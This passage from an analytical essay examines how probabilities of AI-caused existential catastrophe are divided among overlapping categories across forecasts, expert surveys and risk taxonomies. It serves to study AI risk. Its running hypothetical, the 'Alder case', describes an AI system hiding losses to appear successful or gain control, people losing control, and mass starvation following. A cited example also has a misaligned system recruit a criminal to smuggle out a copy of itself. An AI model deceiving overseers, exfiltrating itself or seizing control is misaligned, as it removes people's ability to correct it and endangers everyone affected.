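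Critch may leave out only a few of the existential catastrophes that Christiano includes, although the table suggests that he leaves out many. He argued that people must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction, so he presumably gave little probability to futures in which people survive for long without any. Christiano thought people were fairly likely to survive after a takeover, because AI systems might care about humans a little. This is a real disagreement about what would happen then, and readers can see it only because Christiano separated takeovers from deaths.

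Unlike Christiano's outcomes, Critch's order of events shows that getting past the first dangerous systems might not make people safe. It also gives dates for each stage, but it doesn't show how many people would die in a failure short of extinction, or how likely a permanent dictatorship is.

Neither method fills in the four cells that separate misalignment from competition. In the first row of the table, both authors would choose the same category if the developer had no rivals. Critch's 35% is probably mostly misalignment catastrophes, but a race could be necessary for anywhere from none to all of them.

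Critch's 50% looks more like an estimate of competitive catastrophe, because he wanted global coordination to prevent the "hyper-competitive" economy that AGI would make possible. But successionists might replace humanity deliberately, even without rivals. If they did so with obedient AI, the extinction would belong in the "neither" cell, with other misuse. If the systems running the economy were themselves misaligned, the extinction could be a mixed scenario. The 35% and 50% therefore don't correspond to misalignment and competition, even though the two figures are disjoint.

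Adding Critch's 50% to Christiano's 22% would also be a mistake, because the total of 72% would mix two people's beliefs and count some futures twice. Critch calculated the 50% as an addition to his own 35%. Christiano's figure includes takeovers by later generations of AI, and some of those could follow the gradual loss of control that Critch describes.

### Later figures

Critch's 85% was close to what he had seemed to believe earlier. In another forum exchange, a questioner described him as expecting about an 80% probability of extinction, and he didn't dispute the number. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he wrote with Tsimerman, sorts scenarios in which AI kills all or nearly all humans.

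Christiano gave new takeover figures in November 2026. In lectures in Toronto, he put the risk within three years at about a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). A week later, he told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

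The 10% and the coin flip can't be added, because a takeover within one year is also a takeover within three. The coin flip is also conditional on the fastest possible development, while the 10% seems to include some chance that developers slow down. The 22% from 2023 included the effect of whatever people would do to reduce the risk, so the closest earlier match for the coin flip is the 50% that was conditional on no effort to avoid a takeover. This match is loose, since developers could move as fast as possible and still do some safety work.

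Christiano has become more worried about the near future. His 10% for a single year is almost half of the 22% he once gave with no deadline. But the newer figures don't replace the 46%, because they cover only takeover. His lectures also defined takeover slightly differently, as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and are in charge, and people who want to stop them can't. This definition omits the earlier condition that the systems fail to share human values or care much about people, though he did call the situation terrible.

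The 2026 figures come closer to measuring the effect of a race, because they vary with the speed of development. Christiano told Patel that weak security would put a developer that slowed down at a disadvantage, since rivals could steal its models or methods while it worked on safety. But the figures don't isolate the risk from competition, because a developer with no rivals might also hurry for the money or the scientific benefits.

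## Expert surveys: dividing risk among overlapping causes

Christiano and Critch each divided up their own beliefs. A survey combines the beliefs of dozens or thousands of people, who may put the same future in different categories. Researchers usually report medians, and the medians for separate categories need not add up to the median for the total, even if the categories don't overlap and each respondent's estimates do add up.

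### Five scenarios and a catch-all

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance. They reported the results in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). Assuming that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, the 75 researchers who replied gave the probability of each of five scenarios and of "other scenarios". Two of the five came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

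| Scenario | What happens | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | None |
| Influence-seeking systems | Training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and people go extinct or permanently lose all influence | None |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what people can measure, not what they care about, and people permanently lose some influence | Leaves out cases where either scenario above also occurs |
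| War | Humans fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI | Deliberate human actions must be the immediate cause |
| Misuse | Someone intentionally misuses AI and causes the catastrophe | Leaves out misuse in a war that AI made possible |

The limits in the last column work as partial priority rules. They separate the scenario about easy-to-measure goals from the other two takeover scenarios, and misuse from war. But if one influence-seeking system eventually defeats the rest, no rule determines whether that counts as a takeover by one system or by many.

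The survey results don't give a probability for competition, because competition isn't one of the five scenarios and could contribute to all of them. The Alder case could count as easy-to-measure goals, because the system hides losses to make its results look good, or as influence-seeking if it hides them to gain control. A future where rivals hand power to obedient systems fits none of the five and would go under "other" with everything else the list leaves out.

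Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios weren't mutually exclusive, as several respondents had pointed out. They had gone back and forth on the overlap during about ten trial runs of the survey, as one tester would suggest a change and the next would suggest changing it back.

Respondents may also have divided different totals. The survey defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 in a world without advanced AI, if an aligned system would have prevented it. The organizers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clearer. A respondent who included them would presumably have assigned a larger share to "other" than one who considered only harm caused by AI.

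### Why the medians don't add up

The medians were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other", so they add up to 82.5% at most. The estimates for the three takeover scenarios also seem inconsistent. Their separate medians add up to between 30% and 37.5%, but the median for the three together was 50%.

Both results can be correct. Here are three hypothetical respondents whose answers each add up to 100%:

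| Respondent | Super-intelligence | Influence-seeking | Easy-to-measure goals | All three takeovers | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 5% | 40% | 10% | 55% | 45% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 25% | 45% | 55% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

These people agree that takeover has a probability of about 50%, but each favors a different kind. The median for each scenario doesn't depend on how high the highest estimate is, so the three medians add up to only 30%. Means don't have this problem. Here they are about 18%, 18% and 13%, which add up to 50% before rounding.

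The real answers had a similar pattern. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, but 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. The means, which were 15% to 18% for the five scenarios and 25% for "other", were therefore higher than the medians.

Clarke and colleagues don't report a rule that each person's answers had to add up to 100%, but the means allow a rough check. If everyone had answered all six parts under such a rule, the means would also add up to 100%. In a later breakdown, the means were 16%, 16% and 18% for the three takeover scenarios, at least 15% each for war and misuse, and 25% for "other", for a total of at least 105%. Rounding could explain up to 3 of the extra 5 points.

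One likely reason for the rest is that some respondents skipped parts of the question. The organizers had asked them not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each mean may come from a slightly different group. Some respondents may also have counted the same future under two scenarios.

Counting the same futures twice makes the sum of the estimates too high, but using medians of skewed answers usually makes it too low. The medians can therefore add up to less than 100% even when some futures have been counted twice.

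Clarke later reported that at least a few of the scenarios respondents described under "other" were explicitly variations on the three takeover scenarios. Takeover therefore accounted for between 50% and 75% of the catastrophes, probably closer to 50%. A figure of 50% for the share due to misaligned systems would be slightly too low, because some of the misalignment risk was counted under "other".

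### Medians don't multiply either

Respondents to the same survey estimated the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. Their answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the unpublished full results. The post then treated the 10% as the probability that unaligned AI will cause human extinction, even though the question also covered war, misuse and outcomes short of extinction.

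Multiplying the 10% by the 50% for takeover doesn't reliably correct this, although the result, 5%, is close to Carlsmith's estimate. Suppose three respondents put the total risk at 1%, 10% and 50%, and give takeover 50%, 20% and 80% of that risk. The medians are 10% and 50%, as in the survey, but their estimates for takeover are 0.5%, 2% and 40%, so the median is 2%. Readers can't calculate the real figure from the survey's medians, though Clarke and colleagues could calculate it from the individual answers.

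The blog post also reports that respondents tended to worry slightly more about scenarios related to their own field. Those who worked on policy assigned more risk to war and misuse, and those who worked on technology assigned more to failures of AI design. The differences were about 10% versus 15%. Like the farmers who disagreed about yellow shanks, these respondents may have given more weight to the causes they saw vary in their own work.

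In 2023 a reader tried to use the survey to compare fields of research. He matched each scenario with the field that would make it less likely, and calculated that work on cooperation would be only half as important as work on hard alignment problems. Clarke objected that the scenarios overlap and don't correspond to separate fields. Better cooperation, for example, would probably make both catastrophic misalignment and war less likely. The reader doubted that the takeover scenarios overlapped much with war and misuse. Even if they didn't, his calculation would still leave out cooperation's role in preventing takeovers.

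### Too little research, or AI that doesn't do what people intended

Rob Bensinger took a different approach in May 2021, when he surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk and received 44 replies. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research, and the median answer was 20%. He also asked how likely the same loss of value was to result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended, and the median was 30%. The second question is very close to the definition of a misalignment catastrophe.

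Bensinger didn't mean these figures to be added. A developer might launch a dangerous system because nobody had done the research that would have fixed it, and that outcome would count toward both answers. Of the 43 respondents who gave single numbers, 12 gave answers that add up to more than 100%, including one researcher who answered 98% and 96%.

Subtracting one median from the other is also misleading. The medians differ by 10 percentage points, but the median difference between a respondent's own two answers was 5. Nine respondents gave the same number for both questions, and five gave the higher number to the question about too little research.

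For the comparison in the research question, Bensinger asked respondents to imagine an otherwise similar world in which ten thousand top researchers worked on AI safety for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone built human-level AI. But he didn't mention competition in either question, and respondents' comments show that they counted it under different questions.

| Answer on research | Answer on intentions | The respondent's reasoning | Where competition counts |
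|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 66% | Alignment might always make AI less capable, so competition would lead to doom even after enough research | Intentions only |
| 10% | 5% | A massive research effort might fix failures of coordination, including the production web | Research only |
| 25% | 30% | A world that paused for so much research would be willing to sacrifice competitiveness, which would remove most of the risk | Both |

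The last respondent objected that ten thousand researchers could have 200 years to work only if everyone else agreed to wait. Such a world would differ from ours in how much its companies and countries compete, as well as in how much research it does. Bensinger had told respondents to assume that nothing else changed, but this person found the two changes hard to separate. Christiano had a similar difficulty imagining a world that made no effort to avoid an AI takeover.

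Some respondents also said how much their answers depended on the word "intended". The researcher who gave 96% expected many developers not to care what happened, but assumed they would still, on some level, have expected something other than instant death. Without that assumption, the researcher would have answered about 85%. Another respondent gave 56%, but would have given 38% on a literal reading, because deployers may intend things that are bad for the future. A third gave 50%, but only about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading.

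The same question applies to the production web, where a board's intentions may or may not include its wish to survive. Another respondent asked whether "wanted" meant people's current values or the values they would have after reflection, which is the difference between Kulveit's two standards of alignment. The median of 30% combines answers based on all these readings, so we can't tell from it how many respondents would have called the production web misalignment.

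### A narrower question with a higher answer

Anyone who assigns a 30% probability to existential catastrophe from misalignment should assign at least 30% to existential catastrophe from AI of any kind. Bensinger's question about intentions had a median of 30% and a mean of about 40%, but the overall question in Clarke and colleagues' survey, which covered every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, had a median of only 10% and a mean of 23%.

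The two surveys reached different groups, so this could happen without any individual being inconsistent. Clarke suggested that the gap came from random noise, differences in wording and differences in who replied. Bensinger worked at MIRI, an institute known for its pessimism about AI, and had recently argued on a forum that these risks were high. People who had followed that discussion might have been more likely to give high numbers. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation, but 1 of 43 in Clarke's survey.

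MIRI's share of the replies can't explain the difference in medians by itself. The five MIRI respondents had a median of 70%, but removing them leaves the overall median at 30%. Bensinger also left out everyone who hadn't given an affiliation, since some of them might have worked at MIRI. The median for the rest was still 26%.

Bensinger suggested the answer format as another possible cause. Clarke's survey had people choose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, and the low options came first. This may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger's survey asked for a number instead. Clarke also thought a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been might sound more likely than an "existential catastrophe", although the organizers of both surveys meant roughly the same thing by the two phrases.

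AI Impacts found a similar reversal in a 2022 survey of researchers who had recently published at two leading AI conferences. Differences between groups are a less likely explanation here, because AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different versions of a question about extinction. The median probability was 5% that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome.

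A catastrophe caused by people failing to control advanced AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so the answer to the narrower question should have been no higher than the answer to the broader one. Subtracting the narrower question's 10% from the broader question's 5% to estimate the risk from everything except loss of control would give minus 5%.

AI Impacts repeated the survey on a much larger scale in October 2023. It contacted researchers at 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the two earlier versions and a new one with a time limit.

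| What the question asked about | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Failure to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI in general, within 100 years | – | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The medians make the difference look larger than it was. In 2023 the control question had twice the median of the general question, but the share of respondents answering at least 10% was only 4 percentage points higher. People tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so when about half choose 10% or more, a small change in opinion can double the median. AI Impacts suggested this explanation for the 2022 result.

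The gap could also be due to chance. If the wording made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap of 4 points or more about 9% of the time with groups of this size. The narrower question had the higher median in both years, which makes chance somewhat less likely, but the 2022 groups were small.

AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024. In October 2025 its *FAQ* on the survey described the results as coming soon, but AI Impacts doesn't appear to have published them since.

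### Support theory

Psychologists had found similar reversals long before these surveys. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. They argued that people judge descriptions of events, and not the events themselves. A description brings evidence to mind, and the strength of that evidence is its support. The judged probability of A rather than B is

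s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for B.

A more detailed description usually brings more evidence to mind. In one of their experiments, students estimated the probabilities of different causes of death in the United States. The average estimate was 58% for natural causes, but 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%. Those three categories cover the same deaths as "natural causes" and don't overlap, so the extra 15 points come from describing the deaths in more detail, not from double counting.

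The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose that "an existential catastrophe from AI" has a support of 1 in someone's mind and "no such catastrophe" has 9, so the person puts the risk at 10%. A survey then asks separately about misaligned AI, wars involving AI and all other AI catastrophes. Each description now brings its own examples to mind, with supports of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If the support for "no such catastrophe" stays at 9 each time, the three answers are

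0.6/9.6 + 0.5/9.5 + 0.4/9.4 = 6.3% + 5.3% + 4.3% = 15.8% before rounding.

The person now seems to believe the total risk is almost 16%. A priority rule wouldn't correct this, because no future is in two categories. A survey could ask for the total first and have people divide it, as Clarke and colleagues did by telling respondents to assume that a catastrophe had happened. Even then, respondents may assign more of the risk to categories the survey describes in detail than to those it leaves under "other".

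AI Impacts' result is more extreme than the one about causes of death, because a single part received a higher median than the whole. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found this kind of reversal earlier. They asked one group about a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people, and another group about a California earthquake that caused such a flood. The second group gave the higher probability, because an earthquake is an easily imagined cause of a flood. Similarly, "human inability to control" AI may suggest to people how extinction could happen, while "future AI advances" leaves them to think of a way themselves.

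The 2023 survey provides some further evidence for this explanation. Adding a 100-year time limit also narrowed the general question, but it lowered the share of people who answered at least 10% from 47% to 41%, which is the direction logic requires. A time limit only rules out some futures, whereas naming loss of control also suggests how the remaining ones might happen.

All participants also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the general question about extinction had a mean of 16.2%. If anything, the 9% should have been higher, because respondents were assuming that such powerful AI would exist. Under support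 theory, the lower figure would be due to the four alternatives, each of which brings its own evidence to mind. But making the answers add up to 100% could also have made people more careful.

Another possible explanation is that some people misread the control question. They may have assumed that humans would be unable to control AI, and estimated only how likely this was to cause extinction. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of losing control, and a 20% chance that this would cause extinction, should answer 10% but would answer 20% after this misreading. A reader raised the same worry about Bensinger's survey, where a few answers were above 90%. Nobody appears to have tested how common the mistake was.

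Support theory is therefore a plausible explanation for AI Impacts' reversal, but the survey is only weak evidence for it. The theory can't account for most of the disagreement between surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked people about to attend a discussion at Harvard University a slightly altered version of the general question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean. Most of that difference probably comes from who chose to attend, changes in the question, and more than two years of progress in AI.

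### Rating every risk, or choosing one

The sum of a survey's risk estimates becomes less meaningful as the survey asks about more categories separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave each of 18 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, for example one that killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion.

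Those 18 probabilities add up to more than 180%. The total can exceed 100% because several catastrophes of that size could happen in five years, but it isn't the probability that at least one will. If each risk had a probability of exactly 10%, that probability would be 10% if all 18 described the same event and about 85% if they were independent. A single cyberattack by an AI system with dangerous capabilities could belong to both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks", so at least some of the categories overlap.

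Another method is to have each respondent choose one cause. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question. Kauk also had each model choose the most likely primary cause from a list of four, which included loss of control and competition as separate options.

Each model gave only one cause, so the shares of models choosing each cause can't add up to more than 100%. But Kauk's method lets each respondent decide which cause takes priority, so two models that imagined the Alder case could agree on everything that happened and still choose different causes. The shares also don't measure how much each cause contributes to the risk. If every model thought loss of control made up 40% of the risk and the other three causes 20% each, all of them would choose loss of control,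 and competition would seem to contribute nothing.

Kauk warns that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published surveys of experts, and aren't independent judgments. So agreement between the models and the experts is poor evidence that the experts are right.

### Asking only about the outcome

A survey can avoid these problems by not asking about causes. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked participants for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine were at least 70%.

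This question counts the Alder case once, whether a respondent thinks of it as misalignment, competition or both. One participant wrote that competition between companies and countries would lead people to build superintelligence that humans couldn't keep control of. A survey with separate questions about competition and loss of control might have counted this mixed scenario twice.

The 25% isn't an estimate of AI risk. The question doesn't mention AI, so the figure also includes engineered pandemics and nuclear wars that have nothing to do with AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and expected most of the risk to come from indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapsed. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the 10% from Clarke and colleagues' survey, which covered only catastrophes due to AI and had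 no deadline. The increase from 10% to 25% between 2020 and 2026 might reflect growing pessimism about AI, but it might also come from the different question or respondents.

The results also depend on who takes the survey. A commenter objected that the organizers invited people who mostly shared one set of views, then gave them widely read memos arguing for some of those views. An organizer agreed that there was an effect but thought it was smaller than the commenter suggested, partly because many participants had probably answered before reading the memos.

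The survey did list separate risks in a question about whether the field should put more or less effort into each. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), participants gave an average of +0.78 to takeovers by humans using AI and −0.14 to takeovers by misaligned AI. These scores don't have to sum to a fixed total, so overlap between the two categories is less of a problem. However, they aren't probabilities. A respondent could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still want less effort spent on it because other dangers had received too little.

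The question that left out causes was still unclear, because respondents disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One didn't count a future in which people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, so deliberately handing power to a successor species that kept many of those values didn't count. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their time even now.

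These readings can change an answer as much as the choice of cause can. Most of Duvenaud's estimate of doom, for example, depended on whether he counted humanity's replacement by other beings as bad.

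## Risk taxonomies: which ones allow addition

A survey about the outcome alone avoids double counting, but it doesn't show which dangers make up the total. Showing that requires categories, and researchers have published dozens of sets. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024) reviewed 74 frameworks and found that many are meant to cover every risk, even if one risk then belongs in several categories.

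Adding the probabilities of a taxonomy's categories gives the right total only if the categories are disjoint and exhaustive, meaning that every catastrophe fits exactly one of them. Whether they meet these conditions depends largely on whether they are defined by remedy, cause, intent, outcome or speed.

A longer version of the Alder case can test each scheme. As before, Birch is about to launch, so Alder launches a system that hides losses, and people permanently lose control. Suppose that a few years later the system diverts so much fuel and freight to its own purposes that nearly everyone starves, although it never aims to kill anyone.

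### Sorting by remedy

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI. They group dangers that call for similar countermeasures:

- Misuse means that a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
- Misalignment means that the system knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend.
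- Mistakes are cases where the system causes such harm without knowing it.
- Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, where changing one person's behavior or fixing one system wouldn't have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues call these areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". In their example, a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. Because this is both misuse and misalignment, they would try to keep criminals away from the system and would monitor it as if it were an untrustworthy employee.

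Overlap between risk lists does no harm when a developer uses them to plan defenses. A developer who finds a case on both lists will prepare both defenses, and one who finds it on only one list might miss the other defense. But adding the lists' probabilities counts the shared cases twice, which makes the total too high. Suppose that out of 100 futures, 10 end in a misalignment catastrophe and 6 in a misuse catastrophe, and that 3 futures are in both groups. The sum is 16, but only 13 futures end in catastrophe.

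The scheme also leaves out some catastrophes. A developer who uses its own obedient AI to seize power isn't committing misuse as defined here, because nothing happens against the developer's wishes. The AI is neither misaligned nor mistaken, and the risk isn't structural if stopping one person would have prevented it. The sum of 16 counts 3 futures twice, so it covers only 13 distinct futures. If 4 more futures end in this kind of takeover, the true total is 17 and the sum is too low despite the double counting.

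Competition isn't a separate risk area. Shah and colleagues list a gradual loss of control under structural risks, but they also warn that competitive pressure could lead armed forces to deploy AI that makes disastrous mistakes. The Alder case counts as misalignment because the system knowingly hides its losses. It isn't structural, despite the race, because fixing that one system would have prevented the disaster. If Birch's system had the same flaw and would have caused the same disaster, fixing one system wouldn't have been enough, and the case would be both misalignment and structural. An estimate for "structural risks" on these definitions could therefore leave out many competitive catastrophes.

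### Sorting by cause

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, had earlier named four sources of risk: malicious use, an AI race, organizational failures and rogue AIs. The race category covers competition that pushes people to deploy unsafe systems, and the rogue category covers systems that people can't control. Alder's system belongs in both. Hendrycks and colleagues give competitive pressure as one reason people might deploy systems that later seek power.

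Grey and Segerie classify risks by who or what bears primary responsibility: the people using AI, the AI system itself, or interactions within a larger system. The word "primary" could serve as a priority rule if analysts agreed on how to apply it. But Grey and Segerie chose these categories to aid explanation and expect them to overlap.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes its list of catastrophic risks as "independent". This seems to mean that solving one problem, such as alignment, would leave the others in place. That is a good reason to work on several problems, but it doesn't make the risks mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can't simply be added.

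Slattery and colleagues sort risks by cause without overlap. They collected 1,725 risks from the 74 frameworks and asked whether humans or AI caused each one, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Every risk they coded gets exactly one answer to each question. They code a risk caused by humans and AI together as "other" on the first question. The Alder case would go there, since people launched the system and the system hid the losses.

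The "other" category resembles a separate cell for mixed scenarios, but it also includes risks whose cause was unclear. It holds 21% of the coded risks, but that percentage counts descriptions in documents, and several documents may describe the same danger. It therefore doesn't measure how much of the danger comes from interactions between humans and AI. Only 7% of the frameworks mention risks from interactions among several AI systems, which likewise doesn't show how likely those risks are.

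### Sorting by accountability and intent

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, use a series of yes-or-no questions, modeled on the fault trees that safety engineers draw:

1. Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the AI? If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it was "worse than expected".
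4. Did they intend harm? If not, the type is "willful indifference".
5. Were they acting for a state? The answer separates state weaponization from criminal weaponization.

Critch and Russell's taxonomy sorts harms with a series of yes-or-no questions. The first "no" determines the type, so each harm has exactly one type and the probabilities for the six types can be added. Critch and Russell point out that covering every case doesn't make a scheme useful. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case and allow addition, but it would explain nothing.

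Alder is a unified creator that expected its product to matter. If its directors foresaw a danger to society, the case falls under "willful indifference". If they thought only a few customers would lose money, it falls under "worse than expected". Critch and Russell's production web example falls under "diffusion of responsibility". So two scenarios that both mix misalignment and competition can fall under different types, and readers can't work out from the probabilities of the six types how much of the risk is due to either cause.

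Critch and Tsimerman sort futures in which AI kills nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intended the killing. Their categories are, in order, unintentional, states, institutions, individuals and AI. A case that fits several goes in the earliest one, so the categories don't overlap.

The Alder case counts as unintentional because neither the directors nor the system wanted anyone dead. If the system had meant to kill people, the case would move to the last category, but it would be a misalignment catastrophe either way. Competition can also appear in several categories. If states in an arms race start a war they expect to stay limited and nearly everyone dies, Critch and Tsimerman count the deaths as intentional, because someone intended to kill at least some of the victims.

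The figure for a later category is an additional probability, as with Critch's own 50% for industrial dehumanization. If an AI system deliberately kills everyone in 8 futures out of 100, and a state also intended to kill in 3 of them, the AI category gets 5%. The scheme leaves out futures in which people survive without power or humanity dies out through falling birth rates.

### Sorting by outcome

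Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula for their split between existential outcomes with and without a civilization-scale catastrophe. Write E for an existential outcome, C for a catastrophe of that size involving AI, and Q for the chance of avoiding every existential outcome once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and no C).

In words, the total is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it leads to an existential outcome, plus the chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a probability of 20%, humanity avoids an existential outcome in 70% of those cases, and another 5% of futures reach one without a catastrophe, the total is

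20% × 30% + 5% = 11%.

The 5% is an additional probability, so it is a share of all futures. The formula doesn't require the two terms to have independent causes, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that the causes may interact. For example, competition might raise both terms by weakening the safeguards against a sudden disaster and leading governments to hand over power gradually.

Authors who combine their figures must still agree on what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose one sets the threshold at 100 million deaths and another at a billion. A future with 500 million deaths followed by a permanent dictatorship belongs in the first author's first term but the second author's second term. Adding one author's first term to the other's second term would either count that future twice or leave it out.

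Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging a safety measure by Q alone. Of the 20 catastrophes in the example, 14 are recoverable and 6 aren't. Suppose a measure prevents 10 of the recoverable ones and 1 of the others, and those 11 futures then go well. Of the remaining 9 catastrophes, 4 are recoverable. Q, the chance of recovery after a catastrophe, therefore falls from 70% to 44%, even though the measure reduces the first term from 6% to 5%.

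The Alder case belongs in the second term with its original ending, but in the first with its longer ending, since mass starvation is a catastrophe on any reasonable threshold. The starvation came after the loss of control and didn't cause it, so the first term shouldn't be read as the risk caused by catastrophes. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise distinguish a catastrophe that causes an existential outcome from one that only occurs in the same future.

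### Sorting by speed

Kasirzadeh's decisive and accumulative catastrophes differ in source, scope and speed. In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligent system causes damage that reaches almost every part of society and accelerates immediately. In an accumulative one, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions in particular sectors, and these build up until some event triggers a collapse.

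Alder's system is a single source, but its influence grows over years as ministries and armies adopt it. If a catastrophe must have all three features of a kind to count as that kind, the two kinds don't overlap, but the Alder case fits neither. If one feature is enough, the case fits both. Adding the two kinds therefore either leaves out cases like this one or risks counting them twice. Kasirzadeh says that there may be routes to catastrophe other than these two.

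A catastrophe that builds slowly can end violently. In Kasirzadeh's main example, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and job losses have already weakened society when a cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. This catastrophe is accumulative, but it also belongs in Sienicki and Sienicki's first term. Adding an estimate for accumulative risk to an estimate for that term would count this scenario twice.

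### Describing a scenario along several dimensions

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk by seven features rather than a single label. The features include whether harm is intentional, whether humans or AI cause it, and whether it comes from one agent or several. Sudden loss of control, for example, involves a single AI agent, while gradual loss of control involves many agents and is unintentional.

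Probabilities for separate features can't be added, because "unintentional" and "many agents" can describe the same future. Probabilities for full combinations of features can be added if every future has exactly one value for each feature. Chin's lists allow 192 combinations, which is too many to estimate sensibly, and Chin doesn't assign probabilities to them. It can also be hard to decide which value applies. Chin writes that gradual loss of control may come from AI succeeding or failing at a task, but the summary table lists only success.

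Splitting the original four cells by whether a catastrophe occurred is enough here. The 11% from the earlier formula might then divide as follows.

| | With a catastrophe | Without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both necessary (mixed) | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Only misalignment necessary | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Only competition necessary | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Neither necessary | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Total | 6% | 5% | 11% |

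Misalignment is necessary in 8% of futures and competition in 7%. Adding those gives 15%, but adding the individual cells gives the correct 11%.

### Where the Alder case lands

| Scheme | Sorts by | Place of the Alder case, with the longer ending | Can its probabilities be added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Remedy | Misalignment; also structural if Birch's system had the same flaw | No |
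| Hendrycks and colleagues | Cause | AI race and rogue AIs | No |
| Critch and Russell | Accountability | Willful indifference, if the directors foresaw a danger to society | Yes |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Intent to kill | Unintentional | Yes, but only for the killing of nearly everyone |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Outcome | With a catastrophe | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh | Speed, source and spread | Both or neither | Only if all three features must match, and the sum is then incomplete |
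| Chin | Seven features | A combination that includes "unintentional" | Only for full combinations |

Even where the last column is "yes", estimates can be added only if their categories come from the same scheme. Adding a misalignment estimate based on Shah and colleagues' areas to an unintentional killing estimate based on Critch and Tsimerman's categories would count the Alder case twice.

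## Shared causes: what they do to a total and to the credit for reducing it

Disjoint categories can still share a cause. A taxonomy might put the Alder case in one category and a war between states with obedient AI in another, but a more intense race would make both more likely. A shared cause changes the total less than one might expect. It matters much more when deciding how to reduce the risk, since a single measure could prevent both kinds of catastrophe.

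### Why the two risks rise together

As in the Alder case, a race shortens testing and rewards companies for deploying systems they know to be flawed. Rivals who distrust one another also struggle to agree on a pause, which could prevent both the launch of a misaligned system and a gradual surrender of control to obedient systems.

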